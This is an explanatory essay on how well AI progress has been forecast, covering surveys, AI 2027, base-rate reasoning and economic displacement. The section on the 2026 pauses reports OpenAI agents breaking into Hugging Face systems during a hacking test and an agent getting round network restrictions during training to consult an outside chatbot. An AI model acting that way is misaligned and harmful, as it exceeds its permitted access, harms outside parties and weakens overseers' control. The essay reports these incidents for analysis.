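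| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results happened, which is stronger evidence than one unlikely result would be. They were not independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. Even without independence, the chance of all four could not have been higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per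 cent for the experts. Both groups clearly underestimated AI, though the table is weaker evidence of this than four independent surprises would be.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology can't explain the participants' mistake about AI.

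Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict that a quantity would stay the same (the *no-change forecast*) or that it would continue its current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

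The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes, so these results are little help in deciding whose fears about the distant future to trust. A better comparison may be possible in 2030, when the next large set of questions closes. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

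### More recent forecasts

By late 2025 forecasters had seen several years of surprising results, but the panellists in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, still expected slow progress in programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, that asked panellists to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

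The organisers of that benchmark keep changing its problems, so later systems could score lower on a new set. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set GPT-5.2 attempted had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had between them already solved three. This makes the jump in ability less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The forecast was still too low, since the question was about the highest score.

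LEAP also asked about METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some panellists may have answered after seeing it.

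The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the public's was 2037. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the lead authors estimate a doubling time of four to four and a half months. If that continued, a 3.1-hour horizon would reach eight hours in about six months. The panel must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply, or thought the measure would stop behaving as it had.

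Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. Todd, who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the extremely hard problems in FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also points to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Mathematicians may need several years to validate it, so it is too early to say that the forecast was wrong by 28 years. Zvi, in *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, reports an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a still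 more famous problem, but a claim that large needs better support than a newsletter.

People who already expected rapid progress did much better over a single year. In the survey of 421 forecasters for 2025 that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and about 13 too low on a test of ordinary computer use. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, forecasters expected 88 per cent and the best score was 80.9. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth in the survey, also overestimated that score, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

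One well-known forecast moved later while benchmark scores rose. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the median date on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI was around 2026. By July 2026 it was August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the mathematics section of an American school exam and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The forecast depends partly on whether anyone runs all four tests on one system, which AI companies have little reason to do, so some of the delay may have little to do with ability.

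### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. It is a story, but it contains many numbers that we can check. Lifland says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

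The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast events moved with the scenario's pace. For example, in the scenario the leading companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI, which had been worth $300 billion, reached that level by October, six months after publication, or about a third of the predicted pace. But revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

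Averaging the results by category gives about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise count for too much. If events continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the changes that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

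The group graded its own forecasts, and some grades depended on awkward choices. For example, its published graph of time horizons contained an error. METR's measurements kept up with the trajectory the group's model should have produced, but progressed at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the published graph. According to Todd, the overall figure had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent by August 2026.

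Most forecasts made in April 2025 underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a scenario that somewhat overestimated it can still be one of the more accurate ones. For example, if the scenario allowed twelve months for progress that took sixteen, and another forecast allowed forty-eight, the scenario would be off by four months and the other forecast by thirty-two.

The group moved its own dates later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026, when progress in programming turned out faster than it had expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier still in November 2026. The group now expects that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than its automated ones, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening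 before 2029.

They changed their minds because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at roughly twice its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. METR also measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may rise faster than AI's usefulness in real research.

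Anthropic has made a bolder prediction, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, which can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that outcome about a 6 per cent chance under its own definition of powerful AI.

### Are test scores underestimated and real effects overestimated?

In many of these cases, forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much change in the wider world. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found the same pattern in 69 questions that had closed by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, though this could have been due to chance.

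Prieto doubts that all of these were good measures of AI's effects. One of the computing questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

A scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021 about the years to 2026 has a similar mixture of errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate, though the blog's author worked on *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that largely did not happen.

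Benchmarks may make forecasters look more cautious than they are, because researchers write tests that current AI systems fail. A test that systems already pass can't measure their progress. When the score starts at 7 per cent, a forecast can easily be far too low, but it can be far too high only if the forecaster expected an enormous improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the best systems already scored about 72 per cent when many people made their forecasts for 2025, and those forecasts were too high.

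Revenue is the clearest exception to the other half of the pattern, because it grew faster than forecasters expected. In the survey for 2025, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI notes that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

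Forecasters have also recently underestimated how fast people would start using and paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. LEAP's panellists mostly expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

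Forecasters have overestimated other effects. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster thought that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. Most forecasters expected little change in employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little.

AI revenue also doesn't show who makes the decisions. A company can spend ten times as much on AI as it did last year while its staff still choose what to do with the answers. Handing over a whole job requires somebody to trust the software with the unusual cases too, as with driverless cars.

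Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains some forecasts of this second kind. In January 2026 the author gave an 80 per cent chance to each of five AI achievements by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance to each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes. By 13 August AI had clearly managed two, including a solution to the hardest problem in that year's mathematics olympiad, and had arguably managed another two, including research good enough for a top mathematics journal. But the author knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for a hundred guests, and it was unclear whether one had organised a child's birthday party. Organising these events takes far easier reasoning than the olympiad, but it also requires chasing replies, dealing with suppliers and noticing when a plan is going wrong.

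Data from inside the AI companies suggest a similar gap in AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer.

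Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might take as little as a tenth of that. Adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Naam also had almost no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

The gap between benchmarks and real work matters more if it is growing. If it stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, and task length doubled every four months, real work would run twenty months behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, and adding a fixed number of months to the date when AI passes a test will not predict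 when it can do the real job.

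## When is it reasonable to expect continuity?

Most arrangements that exist this year will still exist next year, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right. Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat that rule, and specialists in other fields have also struggled to beat it. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading models of exchange rates with a forecast that each rate would stay where it was. The models did no better at horizons of up to a year.

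Predicting no change can work well over one year and still fail over a generation. Suppose an arrangement has a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year. A forecast that it will last another year will be right 98 per cent of the time, but the chance that it lasts thirty years is only about 55 per cent (0.98 to the power of thirty). So the success of no-change forecasts is a good reason to expect people to be making the important decisions next year, but a much weaker reason to expect it in 2056. A longer forecast also needs some account of what keeps people in that position.

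### Slow adoption, and people directing machines

The best-known account of this kind is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. But they expect this to take decades, with people and organisations staying in control throughout.

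The essay divides the process into steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and workplaces and laws gradually adapt. Faster progress in the first step doesn't necessarily speed up the others. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

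Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about fifty uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk. Most still used decades-old statistical methods.

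Radiology has outlasted a forecast of its end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The Mayo Clinic is only one hospital, but it adopted AI eagerly, so reluctance to use the technology can't explain why it still employs radiologists.

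Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to monitoring machines. They prefer audits, strict limits on what software may access, and automatic circuit breakers like the ones regulators introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They think that requiring a person to approve every action would either lead that person to approve things without checking them or make the firm lose to a less careful rival. They also expect firms to want control over AI for commercial reasons. Among companies developing driverless cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise lost its licence, partly because of their safety records.

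In such a world, people would keep the authority and set the goals, but software would make most of the decisions, as in the imaginary investment fund. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. Whether that counts as continuity depends on which sense of dominance is meant.

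The argument also depends on how many jobs are like chess, where a player with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about chess, but say that AI should be compared with people using AI, because tools have always been the source of human power. They think few important tasks are like chess, and predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. But if trading copper turns out to be like chess, an owner who overrules the software will usually lose money and will learn not to overrule it.

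The essay calls AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. A reader who finds the prediction reassuring should therefore check whether anyone is following the prescription. The original essay also leaves out military AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what would come after the world they describe.

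In the guide they add that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles are in hospitals and legislatures, and AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. When asked about 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. This is consistent, since the thesis concerns what happens after a breakthrough, but it rules out the kind of evidence that arrives fastest. The remaining evidence is the speed of adoption, which takes years to measure. They admit that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong.

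Narayanan and Kapoor have held to their timescale since. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. *At a glance*, the list of essays they keep on their website, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI won't replace software engineers.

Their emphasis has since changed. The 2025 guide explained why they hardly discussed AI that automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation to study this kind of AI, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. With only two case studies, the result is weak evidence about next year's agents, and they plan to repeat the tests.

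Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. They want to find out, for example, whether regulators could make drug trials faster. But they expect slow change mainly because institutions are slow, so the more such reforms succeed, the sooner change will come.

### Who has to prove what?

The dispute may be more about history than about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Fisher and Severini think the two sides disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will keep overcoming obstacles. In their view, technical knowledge of today's systems can't settle any of these questions.

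Forecasters who expected growth to accelerate and forecasters who expected it to level off have both made mistakes by extrapolating from a curve. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts who thinks growth always levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent and still rising.

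Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof because they must show that machines can be intelligent, that past patterns are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. If each of these claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be only 34 per cent.

This objection works well against people who call the transformation inevitable, but less well against those who think it fairly likely. Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker position is easier to defend. They also say that every position must answer their three questions, including the position that people will still be in charge in 2080. A burden of proof is useful in court because one side wins by default. A pension fund has no such default, so it needs a probability, and it can lose money by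 setting that probability too low or too high.

Machines could also take over many decisions even if not all three claims are true. Software could choose a company's suppliers without being intelligent in any sense a philosopher would accept, and it could reach that point through decades of steady, non-exponential progress. Some of the evidence in *Making AI Inevitable* is also out of date. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from human behaviour won't do better than people, but AI's recent results in mathematics count against this.

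Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in the transformation can help cause it. A company that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it before its rivals do, and its rivals then have a reason to hurry.

### Why people might predict a shift too readily

The most obvious reason to expect continuity is that some forecasts of rapid change are hype. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, remembers meeting in 2017 with a man who is now very famous in Silicon Valley. The man pointed at a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

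Predictions like this can also be profitable. A company raising money for data centres benefits if investors think the economy will soon run on its products. But others can profit from predictions of continuity. A lawyers' association benefits if clients believe they will always need a lawyer, and a firm that sells software for supervising AI benefits if everyone expects supervision to last. A commercial interest is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

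Surveys of experts can also be biased towards predicting a shift, because people who think AGI is important are more likely to answer questions about it. Fisher and Severini look at the surveys that Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. In the more recent survey, 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

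People also tend to judge AI by its best performances. Suppose a program succeeds at planning a conference one time in ten. If two hundred people try it and only those who are impressed post the results online, the public will see about twenty perfect plans and no failures. The next version may succeed three times in ten, but its best results will also be more impressive, so readers will still overestimate what it usually does. Exam results can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which is weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge.

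The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who found a free chatbot useless three years ago may still be judging AI by that experience.

### A new kind of competitor

Even if people often predict a shift too readily, the long record of human dominance may be poor evidence that it will last. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. People kept making the decisions after the arrival of steam engines and electric motors because nothing else could. The record therefore shows that people remained the main decision-makers when they had no competitor, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they have one.

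The moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, survived for millions of years before people arrived in about 1300, and were extinct within roughly 150 years. An estimate of their extinction risk based only on how long they had survived would have been lowest just before people arrived. Humans have a large advantage that the moa lacked, because they build the machines that might displace them. But they would have to use that advantage, and we can't infer whether they will from how long they have been the main decision-makers.

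*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the change could also be very fast. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Taken literally, those figures mean that AI thinking increases roughly 25-fold every year. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people this year, it would do a quarter as much as people next year and about six times as much the year after. Someone who had watched AI contribute almost nothing for a decade would have had good evidence of gradual change until about two years before AI was doing most of the research.

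Fisher and Severini cite one of the skeptics' best pieces of evidence, research suggesting that the output from each unit of research effort halves about every thirteen years. This fall of about 5 per cent a year nearly cancels the growth in human research effort, so progress stays roughly steady. A large new supply of research by machines would upset this balance.

But the estimate measures AI's thinking mainly by computing power and efficiency, and a 25-fold increase in these may not produce 25 times as much useful research. The paper accepts that fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. It also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow, and compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

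Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions will delay change, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that much of it will happen anyway and that institutions will make worse decisions as a result. Which view is right may depend on whether newcomers can bypass slow institutions. A new trading firm doesn't have to wait for older firms to reorganise, but a drug company can't skip clinical trials. Economic limits on automation also matter.

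### Counting the years without a shift

We can try to turn the long record into a probability with the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun would rise tomorrow. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before the first trial, we considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

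If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen next year. The chance that it doesn't happen next year is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that it doesn't happen the year after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these together for *m* years, nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). So the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

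Our species is about 300,000 years old, and in that time nothing has replaced humans as the main decision-makers. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 10/300,011, or about 0.003 per cent, that something will in the next ten years. But we could also start counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. With only seventy years without a shift, the rule gives 10/81, or about 12 per cent. The second estimate is roughly 3,700 times the first, though both are for the same event in the same ten years.

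This is an example of the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is, and often several sets seem reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather count technologies than years. If we counted twenty earlier technologies that were as important as electricity, and none had replaced human decision-makers, the rule would give AI a 1/22 chance, or about 5 per cent, of replacing them.

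Neither of the two figures for the next ten years is a forecast. The first counts hundreds of thousands of years in which there were no machines that could have taken over, which makes the estimated chance of a shift too low. The second leaves those years out, but the same rule applied in 1956 would have given a 91 per cent chance of a shift within ten years, when even Herbert Simon allowed twenty. The rule gives such a high number because it starts by treating every value of the yearly chance of a shift as equally likely, which implies even odds of a shift in the first year. It also uses only the count of years and ignores all other evidence, such as how good the machines are.

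Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, refined the method in a 2021 report on *semi-informative priors*. He was estimating when researchers would develop AGI and also started counting in 1956. But he replaced the even odds for the first year with a much lower chance, based on comparable cases. He considered, for example, how often serious scientific fields achieve their most ambitious goals and how long mathematicians take to prove famous conjectures. He thought a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 was reasonable, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

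If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*F*, then after *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*F* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *F* is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Chance assigned to the first year, 1956 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

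Davidson also tried counting the amount of research or computing instead of years, since a year in which a hundred thousand people work on AI offers a better chance of success than one in which a few dozen do. If the amount of research doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much as the previous seventy. Laplace's rule, applied to small equal amounts of research, would then give about 50 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

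Davidson combined several versions of his estimate and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18. He ignored most evidence about how close researchers already were, because he wanted a starting point that other people could adjust. Much more of that evidence has arrived since 2021. His estimate also covers only whether AGI will exist, and people could have AGI for years and still make the important decisions themselves.

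### Growth that changed speed

Economic growth has sped up in ways that nobody could have predicted by extending earlier trends. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once farming dominated, and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. A forecaster in 1600 would have had thousands of years of evidence for slow growth.

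The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar increase in speed, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. This estimate starts from the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's fitted curve. The actual economy takes roughly twenty years to double, and starting from that figure gives a doubling time of four to seven weeks.

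Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly" suggested a new mode within a century, and two transitions are little evidence. The figures for prehistoric output are also mostly guesses based on population. Still, his account is a good reason not to assume the economy will always grow at about its present rate. It is less useful for predicting who will make decisions, since humans made them during all three modes.

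### The surprise of 1989

In 1989 communist governments across eastern Europe fell within a few months, to the surprise of nearly everyone, including the people who brought them down. "Now Out of Never" (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, quotes a survey taken a few months later that asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before it happened. Only 5 per cent said yes, while 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

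Kuran starts from the fact that many people hid their opposition because showing it was dangerous. Each person had a threshold, the share of the population that had to be protesting before she would join in. He imagined ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first protests whatever happens, which makes 10 per cent, but nobody else will join at that level. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and her threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins too. That makes 20 per cent, which brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer would have seen one protester in both cases until the second person joined.

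Machines could take over decisions through a similar cascade even if nobody was unhappy. Suppose the purchasing directors of ten supermarkets will each let software choose suppliers once a certain share of their competitors have done so. If they have Kuran's ten thresholds, the same small change in one director's opinion will raise the number of automated purchasing departments from one to nine. So even when few firms have handed over their decisions, the rest may be close to doing so.

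But the comparison has limits. East Germans had good reasons to lie to pollsters, while a purchasing director who has thought about it can usually say what would persuade her to use the software, so researchers could measure some of the thresholds in advance. (Employees who secretly let AI do their work are closer to Kuran's protesters.) A cascade among firms would also probably take years rather than weeks, because joining a demonstration takes an evening, whereas handing over a purchasing department means connecting the software to the firm's records and renegotiating contracts.

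Kuran's theory explains why a change may come as a surprise, but it gives no reason to expect one. Governments that people secretly hate can last for decades.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their most advanced work, which is good evidence that people still have authority over it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its account, "Path to Astra". Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" on 31 August that it had responded by stopping outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing some riskier kinds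 of training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got round network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and soon afterwards said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and tool use. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for now.

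These decisions were probably expensive, and both companies had competitors who might have gained from the delay. The companies stopped anyway, so commercial pressure had not yet made stopping impossible. But they still controlled the systems they stopped, and few outsiders depended on those systems. Stopping software that ran a country's payments or hospital supplies would be much harder, even if somebody had the legal right to do it.

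The pauses also don't show that people will know when to stop. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Norbert Wiener worried about this kind of delay in 1960, though this one lasted only about a week and the damage was limited.

Both companies chose to pause, and they could choose differently next time. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Its partial pause in August shows that it was still willing to stop some work without that promise, but not what it would do if stopping meant losing its position for good.

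We also can't tell from the pauses who will effectively decide to resume training. Suppose a company uses its own models to check whether the new safeguards work, and the staff can't follow the analysis well enough to disagree. An executive would still sign the order, but she would be making the decision in name only.

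## What would make machines the principal economic actors?

When a machine can do a task as well as a person, competition holds the human wage for that task close to the machine's cost, because employers will usually compare the two. Suppose a translator charges £25 a page and software produces an equally good page for £2. An agency that keeps paying £25 will lose customers to agencies that use the software, so before long no translator can charge much more than £2 for that kind of page.

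Instead of translating for £2 a page, the translator can move to work that machines do badly or expensively, such as interpreting on a maternity ward. Her earnings will then depend on what that work pays and on how many other translators move into it. Economists disagree about how much work of this kind will remain.

Most of the research is about who does the work and who earns the income. But machines could do most of the work without becoming the principal economic actors, as long as people still made most of the decisions.

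### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until "they were all replaced by tractors".

The number of horses did collapse, but only after a long rise. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2015 that the United States had six times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840, more than 21 million in all. Railways were spreading throughout those sixty years and put the stagecoaches out of business, but people still needed horses to cart goods to and from the stations. Then petrol engines took over the carting and the ploughing too, and by 1960 only about three million animals were left. A forecaster in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of evidence that new machines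 created work for horses. (The country has several million again now, mostly for riding and sport.)

Farmers replaced their horses with tractors when the horses' work was worth less than their feed. Wages could fall below the cost of living in the same way, but people have protections that horses lacked. They can own shares in the tractor company, or vote for a government that taxes the company and pays them a pension. They can also learn new jobs, while horses could do little except pull and carry.

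How well ownership protects people depends on who owns what. Suppose a country's income triples from 100 to 300, while the *labour share*, the part paid to people for their work, falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Income from property rises from 40 to 270, but total wages fall from 60 to 30, so a family that lives on its wages has half as much. In the United States the richest tenth of households own around nine tenths of the shares, so most families would have to rely more on their votes than on their dividends.

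### The tasks that still need people

A tractor could do nearly all of a farm horse's job. When a machine can do only part of a job, the time people need for the rest limits how much they can produce. Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a company's accounts, and software can do nine hours of that work instantly. She still has to spend an hour questioning each company's directors, so in ten hours she can finish ten sets of accounts instead of one. Even if the software gets better at the other tasks, her output can rise at most tenfold.

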